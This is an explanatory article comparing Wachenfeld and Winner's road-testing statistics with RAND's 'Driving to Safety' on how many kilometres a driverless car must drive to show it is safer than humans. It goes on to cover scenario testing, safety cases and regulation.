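# Walther Wachenfeld's road-testing statistics and RAND's "Driving to Safety"

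## Wachenfeld and Winner's argument that test driving cannot release a driverless car

Before a carmaker mass-produces a new model, it has to decide that the vehicle meets its requirements. Engineers call this decision the release for production. For a driverless car, which drives without anyone supervising it, the decision depends largely on whether the car is at least as safe as a human driver. In 2015 and 2016, two groups calculated how far the car would have to drive on public roads to show this from its accident count. Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner at the Technical University of Darmstadt arrived at billions of kilometres, and Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock at RAND, an American research institute, came to a similar result. Both groups concluded that nobody could drive that far before the car goes on sale.

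Wachenfeld, an engineer, and Winner wrote the book chapter that contains the German calculation. The chapter appeared in German in 2015 and in English in 2016. In his doctoral dissertation, *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* (2017), Wachenfeld repeated the calculation with newer figures and worked out how driverless cars might be introduced without the missing proof.

The problem is older than the chapter, and Wachenfeld traces it to a paper that Winner wrote with G. Wolf in 2009. In 2011 Winner and A. Weitzel named it the *Freigabefalle*, or approval trap, in which a carmaker cannot release a driverless car because proving its safety by test driving costs too much. In *Tagungsband MF 5. 2011* (2011), a Darmstadt conference volume, the editors introduced a contribution by the two as an account of the central problems in releasing autonomous vehicles. The English name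 was in use by November 2015, when Winner presented the statistics in *How to Address the Approval Trap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2015) at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer scientists.

### What a licensed driver adds to a test

Daimler reported 36 million test kilometres for the 2009 Mercedes E-Class, and a single driver assistance system can need up to 2 million, according to figures Wachenfeld collected. These drives cover only a small part of what a car will meet in use, but they are enough because engineers are mainly checking whether a driver can control the car. For example, a driver must be able to take over from the cruise control and override the emergency brake. Test drivers work through a set of example situations, and the engineers infer that these drivers, and all other licence holders, will also cope with untested situations.

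The inference rests on the driving licence. German law grants a licence only to people who have reached a minimum age, are physically and mentally fit, have had training and have passed a theoretical and a practical test. Wachenfeld considers the age and fitness rules harder for a machine to meet than the two tests, because they stand in for much experience and ability that nobody examines. A person who meets them has tens of thousands of kilometres of experience as a road user, knows how people behave towards one another, and has trained senses and movements. Wachenfeld knew of no valid method for testing a machine for the same abilities, so without a driver, engineers lose their reason for leaving situations out of testing.

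Test driving also becomes less realistic with a driverless car. A person in the driver's seat supervises the car, which no later user will do, and other road users may behave differently when they see someone there. Carmakers cannot simply copy the approval methods of aviation or the railways, because cars lack the outside controllers and the space legally closed to other traffic that protect aircraft and trains.

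Wachenfeld and Winner therefore supposed that engineers have no substitute for the licence and continue to test cars by driving them on real roads. They then asked how many kilometres it would take to show that the driverless car adds no risk.

### The statistics of rare accidents

Accidents are partly a matter of luck, so a dangerous car can finish a long test without one and a safe car can have one on its first day. To allow for this, Wachenfeld and Winner used the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing any given number of events when the events are independent and occur at a constant average rate. In 1898 Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz applied it to deaths by horse kick in ten Prussian army corps over 20 years, and the counts fitted the distribution well.

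The distribution needs a single number, the expected count, written λ (lambda). For a car on test,

λ = test distance ÷ average distance between events,

and the probability of seeing exactly *k* events is

P(*k*) = λ^*k* · e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!

where e is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k* (with 0! = 1).

Wachenfeld illustrates the role of luck with two cars. One has a human driver, and the other is driverless and twice as safe, meaning that it goes twice as far, on average, between fatal accidents. Each covers twice the average distance that human drivers travel between fatal accidents, so the expected number of fatal accidents is two for the human-driven car and one for the driverless car. But the human-driven car has a 14 percent chance of having none, and the driverless car has a 37 percent chance of having exactly one, so the safer car could easily appear to do worse.

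A useful test has to limit two kinds of error. A car no safer than the benchmark may pass by luck, and Wachenfeld and Winner set the accepted chance of this, the significance level, at 5 percent. A safer car may also fail by luck. They asked for only a 50 percent chance that such a car passes, which is the power of the test (they call it the probability of success).

Accidents do not fit the Poisson conditions perfectly. They cluster at certain places and times, so the test route has to resemble the roads where customers will later drive. The car must also stay the same throughout the test, because a car that learns from one accident changes its chance of having another. Wachenfeld concedes both points but still uses the Poisson distribution as the simplest first approach. Other distributions need more parameters, and nobody will know their values until driverless cars have been in traffic.

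### From 210 million to 6.62 billion kilometres

In 2012, German police recorded 3,375 fatal accidents, and vehicles in Germany covered 709 billion kilometres. This gives a benchmark distance of 210 million kilometres per fatal accident.

If the driverless car were exactly as safe as human drivers, its probability of completing the test without a fatal accident would be e^(−λ), which falls to 5 percent when λ reaches 3.0. The test must therefore cover about three benchmark distances, or 630 million kilometres. Wachenfeld and Winner call this multiple the distance factor.

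Few cars would pass this test, which is designed so that a car only as safe as human drivers passes one time in twenty. To pass half the time, a car needs an expected count of 0.69 fatal accidents over the three benchmark distances, since e^(−0.69) is one half. It must therefore drive 3.0 ÷ 0.69 = 4.3 times as far between fatal accidents as humans do, a ratio called the performance factor.

A less exceptional car has a fair chance of passing only if the test allows some fatal accidents, and each accident allowed makes the test longer. The same calculation gives the following values for a benchmark of 210 million kilometres.

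| Fatal accidents permitted | Distance factor | Performance factor needed to pass half the time | Test distance (billion km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Wachenfeld and Winner rounded the bottom of this range to their best-known figure, 2.1 billion kilometres. This assumes a car about twice as good as human drivers, which needs a distance factor of about ten. The car would have about five fatal accidents during the test and still fail it about half the time. The distance is 58 times what Daimler drove for the E-Class. At €2.65 per test kilometre, Wachenfeld's estimate for vehicles and test drivers, it would cost about €5.6 billion.

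The required test distance is even longer on the Autobahn, which engineers regard as a natural place to begin because the scenery is simple and there are few kinds of moving object. Human drivers there cover 662 million kilometres between fatal accidents, and ten times that is 6.62 billion. A distance factor of ten means driving until human drivers would have had about ten fatal accidents, so the test is longer where people drive more safely. It also gets longer as road safety improves over time. With the 2013 figures, 3,131 fatal accidents in 725.7 billion kilometres, the benchmark distance for all German roads rises to 231.8 million kilometres and the test distance to 2.3 billion.

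The two engineers presented this as a thought experiment with freely chosen assumptions. They set the condition that a driverless car should add less risk than it avoids, but called it in no way imperative. A society might accept somewhat more risk in return for other benefits. Some of their other choices, though, make the distance too short. A power of 50 percent is lenient. Raising it to 80 percent for a car twice as good would take a distance factor of about 19, or some 4 billion kilometres. Strictly, any change to the system would also mean driving the whole distance again, and testing the car both with and without passengers could double it. The exact distance therefore matters less than the fact that any such distance is far more than a carmaker can afford to drive.

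### Shortening the test

Wachenfeld and Winner saw three ways to reduce the test driving. One is for a carmaker to introduce automation in steps, so that each release adds a little to functions that already have approval. The steps might extend the speed, area of use or level of automation. A developer would like to start in an Autobahn traffic jam, where speeds are low and few other road users can enter the scene, but a statistician would start wherever humans drive worst, because the benchmark distance is shortest there.

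Engineers can also reduce the number of situations they test. They can search recorded drives for critical situations and assume that a car that handles those will handle milder ones, or have a computer vary the conditions until it finds the worst case. Both methods need a valid measure of how critical a situation is, and Wachenfeld found none. Others try to prove mathematically that a vehicle's safety concept avoids collisions, but such a proof holds only as far as the model matches real road conditions.

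The remaining option is to replace the public road with a test track or a simulation. Simulated tests can run day and night, in parallel, and before a prototype exists. Regulators had already accepted simulation for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Under a United Nations rule, a manufacturer that has physically tested one version of a vehicle may show by simulation that its other versions comply. Wachenfeld knew of no other example.

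Wachenfeld warned that a simulated test counts only if the simulated sensors, roads and road users behave like real ones, which engineers can check only against real driving. Some of this driving is easier to collect, since the driverless car need not do all of it, and engineers can check a radar model separately from a traffic model. But there is more to check, including how other people drive. Wachenfeld had seen no proof that simulation would reduce the overall effort for the first generation of driverless cars. For later versions, he thought it might reduce the effort by orders of magnitude once the tools exist. He therefore supported the research projects then starting on test cases and simulation, but expected them to leave some uncertainty about the first cars on sale.

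### Releasing the car under uncertainty

Wachenfeld starts his dissertation from this remaining uncertainty and asks whether anybody can prove a car unsafe if nobody can prove it safe. Suppose a car has had two fatal accidents and the permitted error is 1 percent. The car is provably safer than human drivers if it has covered at least 8.4 benchmark distances, and provably less safe only if both accidents happened within 0.15 benchmark distances. Between those limits, neither can be proved from the record, and a carmaker with a normal budget and a reasonably good car will end up there.

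Wachenfeld responds by dividing the safety requirement in two. Users choose to ride in the car and benefit from it, so he asks only that they be told the best and worst safety levels that the record still allows. For other people on the road, who have not made that choice, he requires that accidents involving driverless cars stay below a number fixed in advance. Since nobody yet knows how often the car crashes per kilometre, he proposes controlling the number of kilometres driven, citing the Renaissance physician Paracelsus on the principle that the dose makes the poison.

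Wachenfeld's example is a fictitious driverless function for the Autobahn, where there was one fatal accident per 592 million kilometres in 2013. To find a tolerable number of additional fatal accidents, he measured how much the yearly count on the Autobahn deviated from its trend between 1992 and 2014. The standard deviation was 39, so up to 39 additional accidents would be indistinguishable from ordinary yearly variation. This is a weak ethical argument, since people would still die in the accidents that the statistics cannot reveal. Wachenfeld proposed it for debate and also ran his calculations with limits of 3 and 0.

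The rule for the fleet combines two cautious figures. The first is the tolerated number of fatal accidents, lowered from 39 to about 30 so that bad luck alone has at most a 5 percent chance of pushing the fleet over 39. The second is the car's worst-case accident rate. After 29.6 million test kilometres without a fatal accident, the car might still, at the 5 percent level, have one every 9.9 million kilometres. Multiplying the two figures gives the whole fleet a limit of about 300 million kilometres in a year, enough for about 75,000 cars at average Autobahn mileage. From then on, the customers' driving counts as test distance. Kilometres without a fatal accident improve the worst case and raise the limit, and a fatal accident lowers it.

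The starting value of 29.6 million kilometres is one of three that Wachenfeld compared. It is long enough that a fatal accident immediately afterwards would not yet prove the car worse than human drivers. The shortest, 2.67 million, is the point at which another test kilometre costs more, in test expenses and lost benefit to users, than the worst-case accident bill for a kilometre of ordinary use. The longest, 100 million, is a forecast from the literature. None of these distances would show much about the car's safety in advance. At the stricter 1 percent level, a car that had driven 100 million kilometres without a fatal accident could still be 27 times worse than the human benchmark, and one that had driven 2.67 million could be about a thousand times worse. For comparison, German motorcyclists in 2013 died about 15 times as often per kilometre as people in cars.

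Wachenfeld then simulated up to 30 years of use in 108 combinations of test distance, tolerated accidents, method of setting the tolerance and true safety of the car. With 39 accidents tolerated, a car 1.34 times as good as the average driver was proven safe in the fourth year of use whichever test distance he chose, because the fleet drove almost all of the necessary kilometres after its release. Its permitted driving levelled off at roughly a tenth of all Autobahn traffic. The rule thus limited the use of a car that was safer than the people it would have replaced, which Wachenfeld counts as lost safety. Cars five and ten times worse than the benchmark were detected within half a year.

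The tolerated number made far more difference than the test distance. With a tolerated number of 3, the same good car was still unproven after 30 years. With 0, the fleet stayed below 2,000 vehicles in a country with more than 50 million.

The simulation assumes more favourable conditions than a real introduction would have. Its cars, traffic and demand never change, and its accidents always occur at their average intervals. Because real conditions do change, Wachenfeld suggests judging the fleet only on its most recent kilometres and continuing to count after the proof, since a proof from past driving is valid only for the past. He would not automatically ban a car that turned out less safe than human drivers, because some limited use might still be worth the risk. The whole scheme depends on how many accidents to tolerate, which Wachenfeld leaves open as a question about how much harm from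 a machine people will accept when they are exposed to it.

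## RAND's calculation and how it compares with the German one

RAND published its calculation in April 2016, and a journal version followed in December. The obvious way to measure a driverless car's safety is to drive it in real traffic and compare its record with that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how many miles this would take. Kalra's spouse was then a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. The paper discloses this and states that neither the spouse nor Google influenced it.

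Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles, which gives a benchmark of one death per 92 million miles (148 million kilometres) or so. Google's fleet of 55 cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015, with 11 crashes, two of them involving injuries, and no deaths. At the human rate, about 0.014 deaths would be expected over that distance, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence of how Google's cars compared with human drivers on fatalities.

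### Three questions about deaths

The simplest test asks how far the cars must drive without a single death to show that their death rate is no higher than the human one. Let *F* be the probability of a death in any one mile, and *R* = 1 − *F* the probability of a mile without one. The probability of *n* such miles in a row is *R*^*n*, and the confidence level *C* that the test provides is

*C* = 1 − *R*^*n*, which gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln *R*.

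With the human death rate and 95 percent confidence, equivalent to the 5 percent significance level in the German test, *n* is 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock call this a lower bound because real cars will eventually have fatal crashes. They add that carmakers sometimes accept 50 percent confidence for single components. At that level the formula gives 64 million miles, but a car no safer than human drivers would pass half the time.

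A developer might instead want to measure the car's death rate to a given precision. If *x* people die over *n* miles, the estimated rate is *x* ÷ *n*. A Poisson count of *x* varies by about √*x*, so the 95 percent confidence interval reaches 1.96√*x* to either side, and the relative error is 1.96 ÷ √*x*. To get this down to 20 percent, the developer needs

*x* = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths.

At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. A safer car would have to drive farther to reach the same number of deaths. Estimating the fatality rate to within 5 percent would take about 1,500 deaths and 141 billion miles.

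The German test asks whether the car is safer than human drivers, and Kalra and Paddock ask this too. They write the required distance as

*n* = *c* × (1.645 + *z*)² ÷ (*h* − *c*)²

where *h* is the human death rate per mile and *c* is the car's. The number 1.645 corresponds to a significance level of 5 percent, and *z* depends on the power of the test: it is 0 for a power of 50 percent and 0.842 for 80 percent. For a car with a death rate 20 percent below the human one, the distance is 5 billion miles at 50 percent power and 11 billion at 80 percent. Because the difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, small improvements are extremely hard to detect. An improvement of 5 percent would take 215 billion miles at 80 percent power, a figure that Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

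### Injuries, crashes and the fleet of 100 cars

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same formulas give much shorter distances. The years in the table are for a fleet of 100 cars.

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
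| Rate known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20 percent lower than the human one, at 80 percent power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Kalra and Paddock conclude that a statistical comparison seems possible only for crashes, and even that may take years. The crash figures are also the least certain, because people do not report every crash. They cite an estimate that 60 percent of crashes and 25 percent of injuries go unreported. If so, the human crash rate would rise from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles, and the distances in the last column would halve. A company that records every minor crash would also look worse than it should compared with human drivers who do not. Wachenfeld mentions this bias too.

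The RAND paper's well-known figure of "hundreds of years" depends on its assumed fleet of 100 cars, which drive 24 hours a day, every day of the year, at an average of 25 miles per hour, and so cover 21.9 million miles a year. This was generous for 2016, when no known test fleet was as large. The assumed fleet would have matched Google's whole test record in about three weeks. On the same schedule, 10,000 cars would drive 11 billion miles in about five years, a distance American drivers together cover in about a day and a half. But a company cannot put that many cars on the road before it has permission to sell them or carry passengers in them.

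### The assumptions behind both calculations

Both groups assume that the events they count are independent and occur at a constant average rate. Wachenfeld defends these assumptions one by one, whereas Kalra and Paddock adopt them without much discussion. In the journal version, Kalra and Paddock add that the test miles must match human driving in climate, terrain and congestion. If a tenth of human miles are in snow, a tenth of the test miles must be too.

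Independence is harder to defend for RAND's figures, because Kalra and Paddock count deaths while the Germans count fatal accidents, and deaths in the same crash are not independent. Wachenfeld quotes a European review of road safety data which says that the Poisson distribution applies to the number of accidents, not the number of victims. Deaths therefore vary more than RAND's formulas allow. If one fatal crash in ten killed two people and the others killed one, the variance of the death count would be about 18 percent larger than the Poisson value, and the test would need about 18 percent more miles. This error is small compared with the effect of the other assumptions.

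RAND's calculation also assumes, like the German one, that the car stays the same throughout the test. The April RAND report does not discuss this assumption. The journal version lists it among the reasons the calculated distances are too short, since developers will improve their cars during a test that lasts for years. A calculation that holds everything constant can still be useful as a best case, as a safety researcher argued in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. If a claim about a car would lack support even in that best case, it is certainly too optimistic.

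Both groups treat the human accident rate as a known number. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that it is uncertain, because a single year's count is only an estimate, crashes go unreported and human driving keeps getting safer. For deaths, the random error in a single year's count hardly matters, since it is about half a percent for a count of 32,719, but the trend matters much more. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, or about 2.4 percent a year. If that had continued, human drivers would have been as safe as a car 20 percent safer than the 2013 average in about nine years, long before RAND's fleet of 100 had finished its test. Kalra and Paddock suggest treating the human rate as uncertain too, which would require still more miles.

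The human accident rate also depends on which vehicles and accidents are counted. RAND's rate includes motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Leaving them out would lower the human rate and lengthen the test. Kalra and Paddock include them because driverless cars might one day replace all kinds of road travel, including some motorcycling. Neither calculation separates accidents that the tested car causes from those in which another driver hits it. Wachenfeld reports that German drivers were responsible for 55.9 percent of their accidents in 2013, so counting only these would make the benchmark distance longer. He doesn't make this adjustment because nobody had comparable figures for automated cars.

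### The two results in benchmark distances

It is hard to compare 5 billion miles per test in one country with 2.1 billion kilometres in another, especially when one group counts deaths and the other counts fatal accidents. Dividing each test distance by its own benchmark distance removes these differences and leaves the distance factor. If *A* is the fraction by which the car's rate is below the human one, RAND's formula becomes

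distance factor = (1 − *A*) × (1.645 + *z*)² ÷ *A*².

The German method instead looks for the shortest test in which the exact Poisson probabilities meet both the significance level and the required power. With a significance level of 5 percent throughout, the two methods give these distance factors:

| Case | Power | RAND | German method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events during the test | not set | 3.0 | 3.0 |
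| Car's rate 20 percent lower | 50 percent | 54 | 63 |
| Car's rate 20 percent lower | 80 percent | 124 | about 140 |
| Car's rate half as high | 50 percent | 5.4 | 9 to 10 |
| Car's rate half as high | 80 percent | 12 | 19 |

The methods agree when there are no events, although RAND uses the binomial distribution for this case and the Germans use the Poisson. The binomial treats each mile as a separate trial that ends with or without a death. At a probability as low as one death in 92 million miles, the two distributions are nearly identical, and Wachenfeld derives the Poisson from the binomial.

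The two calculations differ in the other rows because RAND replaces the Poisson distribution with a normal curve. For a car that is 20 percent safer than human drivers, at 50 percent power, RAND's test lasts until human drivers would have caused 54 deaths and the car is expected to cause 43. RAND's formula calculates the random variation from the 43 deaths. But a car no safer than human drivers would be expected to cause 54, and that number varies more. RAND's test is therefore slightly too short, and such a car would wrongly pass about 7 percent of the time instead of 5.

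The error is larger for a car that is twice as safe. Kalra and Paddock say the normal curve is suitable when more than 30 failures are expected, and they point to an exact method for smaller numbers. For this car, the expected number is 2.7. It would pass with two deaths or fewer, but a car no safer than human drivers would also pass about 9 percent of the time. The expected number is above 30 only for improvements of up to about 23 percent at 50 percent power, or 31 percent at 80 percent power, yet RAND's graphs extend far beyond this range.

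For an improvement of 90 percent, the formula gives 70 million miles at 80 percent power. This cannot be right, since even a test with no deaths takes 275 million miles. The German method gives about 435 million miles, which would take RAND's 100 cars 20 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock are therefore right that such a fleet could not practically demonstrate any improvement in the death rate between 5 and 90 percent, even though their formula is unreliable for the larger improvements.

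Most of the difference between the best-known totals comes from how much safer each group assumed the car to be. RAND's 5 billion miles are 8 billion kilometres, nearly four times the German 2.1 billion, and both figures are for a power of 50 percent. Assuming a car that is 20 percent safer, as RAND did, instead of twice as safe multiplies the German distance by about six. RAND's approximation and shorter benchmark distance reduce the ratio to about four. Wachenfeld and Winner would have arrived at about 13 billion kilometres if they had assumed a 20 percent improvement. With the exact method and a car twice as safe, RAND would have reported slightly under 1 billion miles. Both groups presented their assumption as an example and had no evidence for it. RAND's figure of 11 billion miles is higher still because it also requires a higher power.

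Both calculations also depend on which question society wants answered. Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test, which would show only that the car is not worse than human drivers by more than a small agreed amount. If people tolerated a death rate up to 20 percent above the human rate, and the car's rate was actually 20 percent below the human rate, RAND's formula would give about 3 billion miles at 80 percent power instead of 11 billion. That is still far too many for a test fleet.

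### Pilot studies and limited fleets

Kalra and Paddock list alternatives to road testing similar to the German ones, including simulation, mathematical modelling, tests of selected scenarios and intensive testing of hardware and software. They too expect some uncertainty to remain when the first self-driving cars go on sale.

Kalra and Paddock write that pilot studies may be an essential step between testing and widespread use, with developers, insurers, governments and consumers sharing the liability for accidents. They also write that regulation should be adaptive, meaning that regulators plan from the start to revise it. Regulators would gather new evidence, for example from the pilots, have safety boards review it at fixed times, and change the requirements in response. Kalra and Paddock cite the staged licensing of new medicines as one model.

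Wachenfeld's limited introduction, in which the permitted size of the fleet grows or shrinks with its accident record, is a detailed example of such a policy. He gives a formula for how many kilometres the fleet may drive, while Kalra and Paddock do not say how large a pilot should be or what result should end it. They do consider who pays when something goes wrong. They also expect the rules to change along with the technology, whereas Wachenfeld's formula works best if the car stays the same. Both proposals expose the public to a car that nobody has proved to be as safe as a human driver.

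Winner later moved closer to RAND's position. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, proposed monitoring all incidents after the cars are introduced and updating the system whenever a safety problem appears. They drew on the history of airliners, where each new generation started with a higher rate of fatal accidents than the aircraft already in service and had the lowest rate after five to ten years. They thought it possible, if not likely, that automated vehicles would follow the same pattern. The comparison supports close monitoring, but authorities supervise air traffic much more strictly than road traffic. Frequent updates also make the statistical proof harder, because the kilometres driven before an update are weaker evidence of how safe the car is afterwards.

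### What the two groups claimed

Neither version of the RAND paper cites Wachenfeld or Winner. The English translation of the German chapter did not come out until the same year as RAND's report. Kalra and Paddock may have known of the German work, but nothing in their paper suggests that they built on it. Wachenfeld does cite RAND in his dissertation, submitted in October 2016, and writes that Kalra and Paddock take a similar approach, reach corresponding results and propose similar actions. This describes the method and conclusion fairly, though the totals differ by a factor of four or more.

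The conclusion they share is narrower than often assumed, because it covers only what test driving can prove before the cars are in widespread use. Among their key findings, Kalra and Paddock write that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence "at least for fatalities and injuries", and they call the distances impossible if the aim is to demonstrate safety before the cars are released for consumer use. Wachenfeld likewise says that a statistical proof from real driving is not economically feasible before the cars are in mass use. Junietz and colleagues also say that nobody can prove superior safety statistically without first introducing the cars to the market.

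Kalra and Paddock estimate that 100 cars could show a 20 percent lower crash rate in three years. Even for deaths, their calculation rules out a proof only while the fleet is small. In Wachenfeld's simulation, customers' driving could supply the proof within a few years of release. People often shorten Kalra and Paddock's result to the claim that driving can never show whether a driverless car is safe. Their own figures do not support that claim, although they encouraged it by writing that developers "cannot drive their way to safety".

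## What regulators and companies did with the result

If test driving cannot show that a driverless car is safe before it goes on sale, carmakers and regulators need other evidence. Since 2016 they have mostly turned to selected test situations, simulation and written safety arguments. Several of the engineers who developed these methods cite Wachenfeld and Winner, and the BMW engineers among them also cite Kalra and Paddock. It is harder to show that either calculation influenced the regulators.

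### PEGASUS and ENABLE-S3

In his dissertation, Wachenfeld named two publicly funded projects as examples of research on alternatives to distance. The German project PEGASUS concentrated on which situations to test, and the European project ENABLE-S3 concentrated on the tools for testing them. He saw both as complements to his own work on accident counts. He also suggested that passing a set of test cases might count as having driven a certain distance, which would require a rate for converting test cases into distance.

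PEGASUS began in January 2016 and ran for 42 months on a budget of €34.5 million. Its 17 partners included Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel, Volkswagen and Winner's university in Darmstadt. *Database Approach for the Sign-Off Process of Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Pütz, Zlocki and colleagues, cites Wachenfeld and Winner as the source for a necessary test distance of at least 240 million kilometres, depending on the type of accident.

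Udo Steininger of the testing company TÜV SÜD presented the project's results in June 2019 in a talk called *How Safe Is Safe Enough*. He started from 614 million kilometres between fatal motorway accidents and required half the human risk, at 95 percent confidence, which gave a test distance of 6.14 billion kilometres, or 16,000 times the distance to the moon. The slides cite neither Wachenfeld and Winner's calculation nor RAND's, but Wachenfeld and Winner used the same multiple of ten for a car twice as good, and Steininger wrote a paper with Winner the same year. He also listed RAND among the project's American contacts.

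ENABLE-S3 was larger, with 68 partners in 16 countries and a budget of €68 million, and it also covered ships, trains, aircraft, farm machines and medical devices. Its final summary, *Testing & Validation of Highly Automated Systems* (2019), cites a 2013 talk by Winner and Wachenfeld for the estimate that a proof would take more than 100 million kilometres. The partners therefore moved most of the testing into simulation. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, one official aim was to cut test effort by at least 50 percent. Halving the effort would help in ordinary development, but it would still leave more than a billion of the 2.1 billion kilometres to drive.

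### How scenarios are meant to replace distance

Most of a long test drive is uneventful. Scenario-based testing leaves out the uneventful parts and puts the car straight into situations that might cause an accident.

PEGASUS used as its example an automated driving function for motorways, at speeds up to 130 kilometres per hour. Engineers first describe a situation in words, such as a car approaching the end of a slow traffic jam on a bend in the rain. They then give each feature a range, such as 80 to 130 kilometres per hour for the car's speed, 0 to 30 kilometres per hour for the jam's speed, and 2 to 4 metres for the lane width. Finally, they choose one value from each range to produce a test that a computer can run, such as a car driving at 100 kilometres per hour, 200 metres from a jam moving at 30 kilometres per hour.

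The situations come from recorded drives, accident databases, driving simulators and expert knowledge. The software that Pütz and colleagues describe converts the recordings to a common format, finds the passages that match a known scenario and collects their values into distributions. Engineers use these distributions to choose test cases. They also record how often each situation occurs, how serious it is and how well human drivers cope with it.

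A simulator then varies the values to look for crashes. Engineers repeat selected cases on a test track, using remotely guided vehicles and soft targets that the car can hit safely. They also drive on public roads, partly to find situations missing from the database.

The saving in distance can be very large. If a dangerous type of lane change occurs once in 100,000 kilometres, a thousand simulated examples replace 100 million kilometres of waiting for it. In principle, engineers could then calculate the car's accident rate without driving the full distance:

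accident rate = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + *f*₃*p*₃ + …

where *f* is how often a scenario occurs per kilometre and *p* is the probability that the car crashes in it. The result is only as good as these inputs. An unrealistic simulated radar makes *p* wrong. Recordings of human traffic may make *f* wrong, because other people may behave differently around a driverless car. The sum also leaves out every scenario that nobody has thought of.

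Pütz and colleagues accept that the release depends on showing that the list of scenarios is complete. They consider this more reasonable than relying on mileage alone, but their paper leaves the proof as a task for the project. Completeness is difficult to prove. If engineers recorded 10 million kilometres of traffic and found nothing missing from their list, an unlisted situation could still occur every 3.3 million kilometres, according to the Poisson distribution at the 5 percent level. That is about 60 times in the 210 million kilometres that Germans drive between fatal accidents. Most of these situations would be harmless, but the recordings cannot show how many would be dangerous.

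Steininger concluded in his talk, as in his paper with Winner, that a valid statistical proof has to wait until the cars are on the market. PEGASUS thus produced a testing method but did not remove the uncertainty that Wachenfeld and Winner had described. A successor project, VVM (2023), extended the method to city traffic and used its results as evidence in a safety case. In Britain, Zenzic (2022), an organisation for self-driving research, described the same move away from relying on distance driven in a report on checking simulations.

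### Safety cases and formal rules

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by several kinds of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. BMW built one for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour while the driver looks away. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the system's release and approval. It cites Wachenfeld and Winner, and Kalra and Paddock, on the approval trap, and gives that trap as the reason for not measuring the car's failure rate by field testing alone. This is clear evidence that the two calculations influenced the safety case for a car on sale.

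BMW's engineers estimate how often individual parts fail and calculate the risk of the whole car from that. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with three sensors, any two of which must detect a pedestrian before the car brakes. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about

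(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) ÷ 1002² = 0.000011.

Engineers testing only the complete system would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate. Knowing how the system works reduces the data they need by a factor of 100.

The reduction depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose low sun or heavy spray blinds two sensors at once in one encounter out of 10,000. The true failure probability is then about ten times the estimate, yet a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90 percent chance of containing no such case. BMW's method includes a separate analysis of dependent failures, but joint failures, like fatal accidents, are hard to find because they are rare. The engineers also admit they may have overlooked some hazards. They recommend monitoring customers' cars around the clock and shutting the system down in any area where incidents cluster.

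Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver assistance technology, had made a similar argument in 2017. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua set a target of one death per billion hours of driving. They estimated that showing this statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, repeated for each new version of the software. They proposed mathematical rules for such things as following distance, designed so that a car never causes an accident if it obeys them and perceives the road correctly. The rules do not guarantee correct perception, so Mobileye, like BMW, relied on separate sensor systems that are unlikely to fail together.

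### Regulation without a required proof

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle. The other, a global technical regulation, can also serve countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

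Under the global regulation, a manufacturer must have a safety management system and test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also write a safety case and report on the car's performance after release. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) does not mention a minimum test distance, Wachenfeld's calculation or RAND's. The rules fit the conclusion that Wachenfeld and RAND reached, but that is not evidence that the rules were based on it.

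Under the UN rules on automated driving, the manufacturer has to show that the car poses no unreasonable risk. It can argue this without proving statistically that the car is safer than human drivers. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

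The European Union had already adopted its own rules, Regulation 2022/1426, which also combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and suggest a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Demonstrating that rate at the 5 percent significance level would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 34 years for RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars driving day and night. A manufacturer therefore has to support the number with models and other evidence, as BMW did.

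Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving cars are to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, but it does not set a test distance. These drivers presumably go farther between accidents than the average driver, so a statistical proof would take even more driving than the two calculations suggest.

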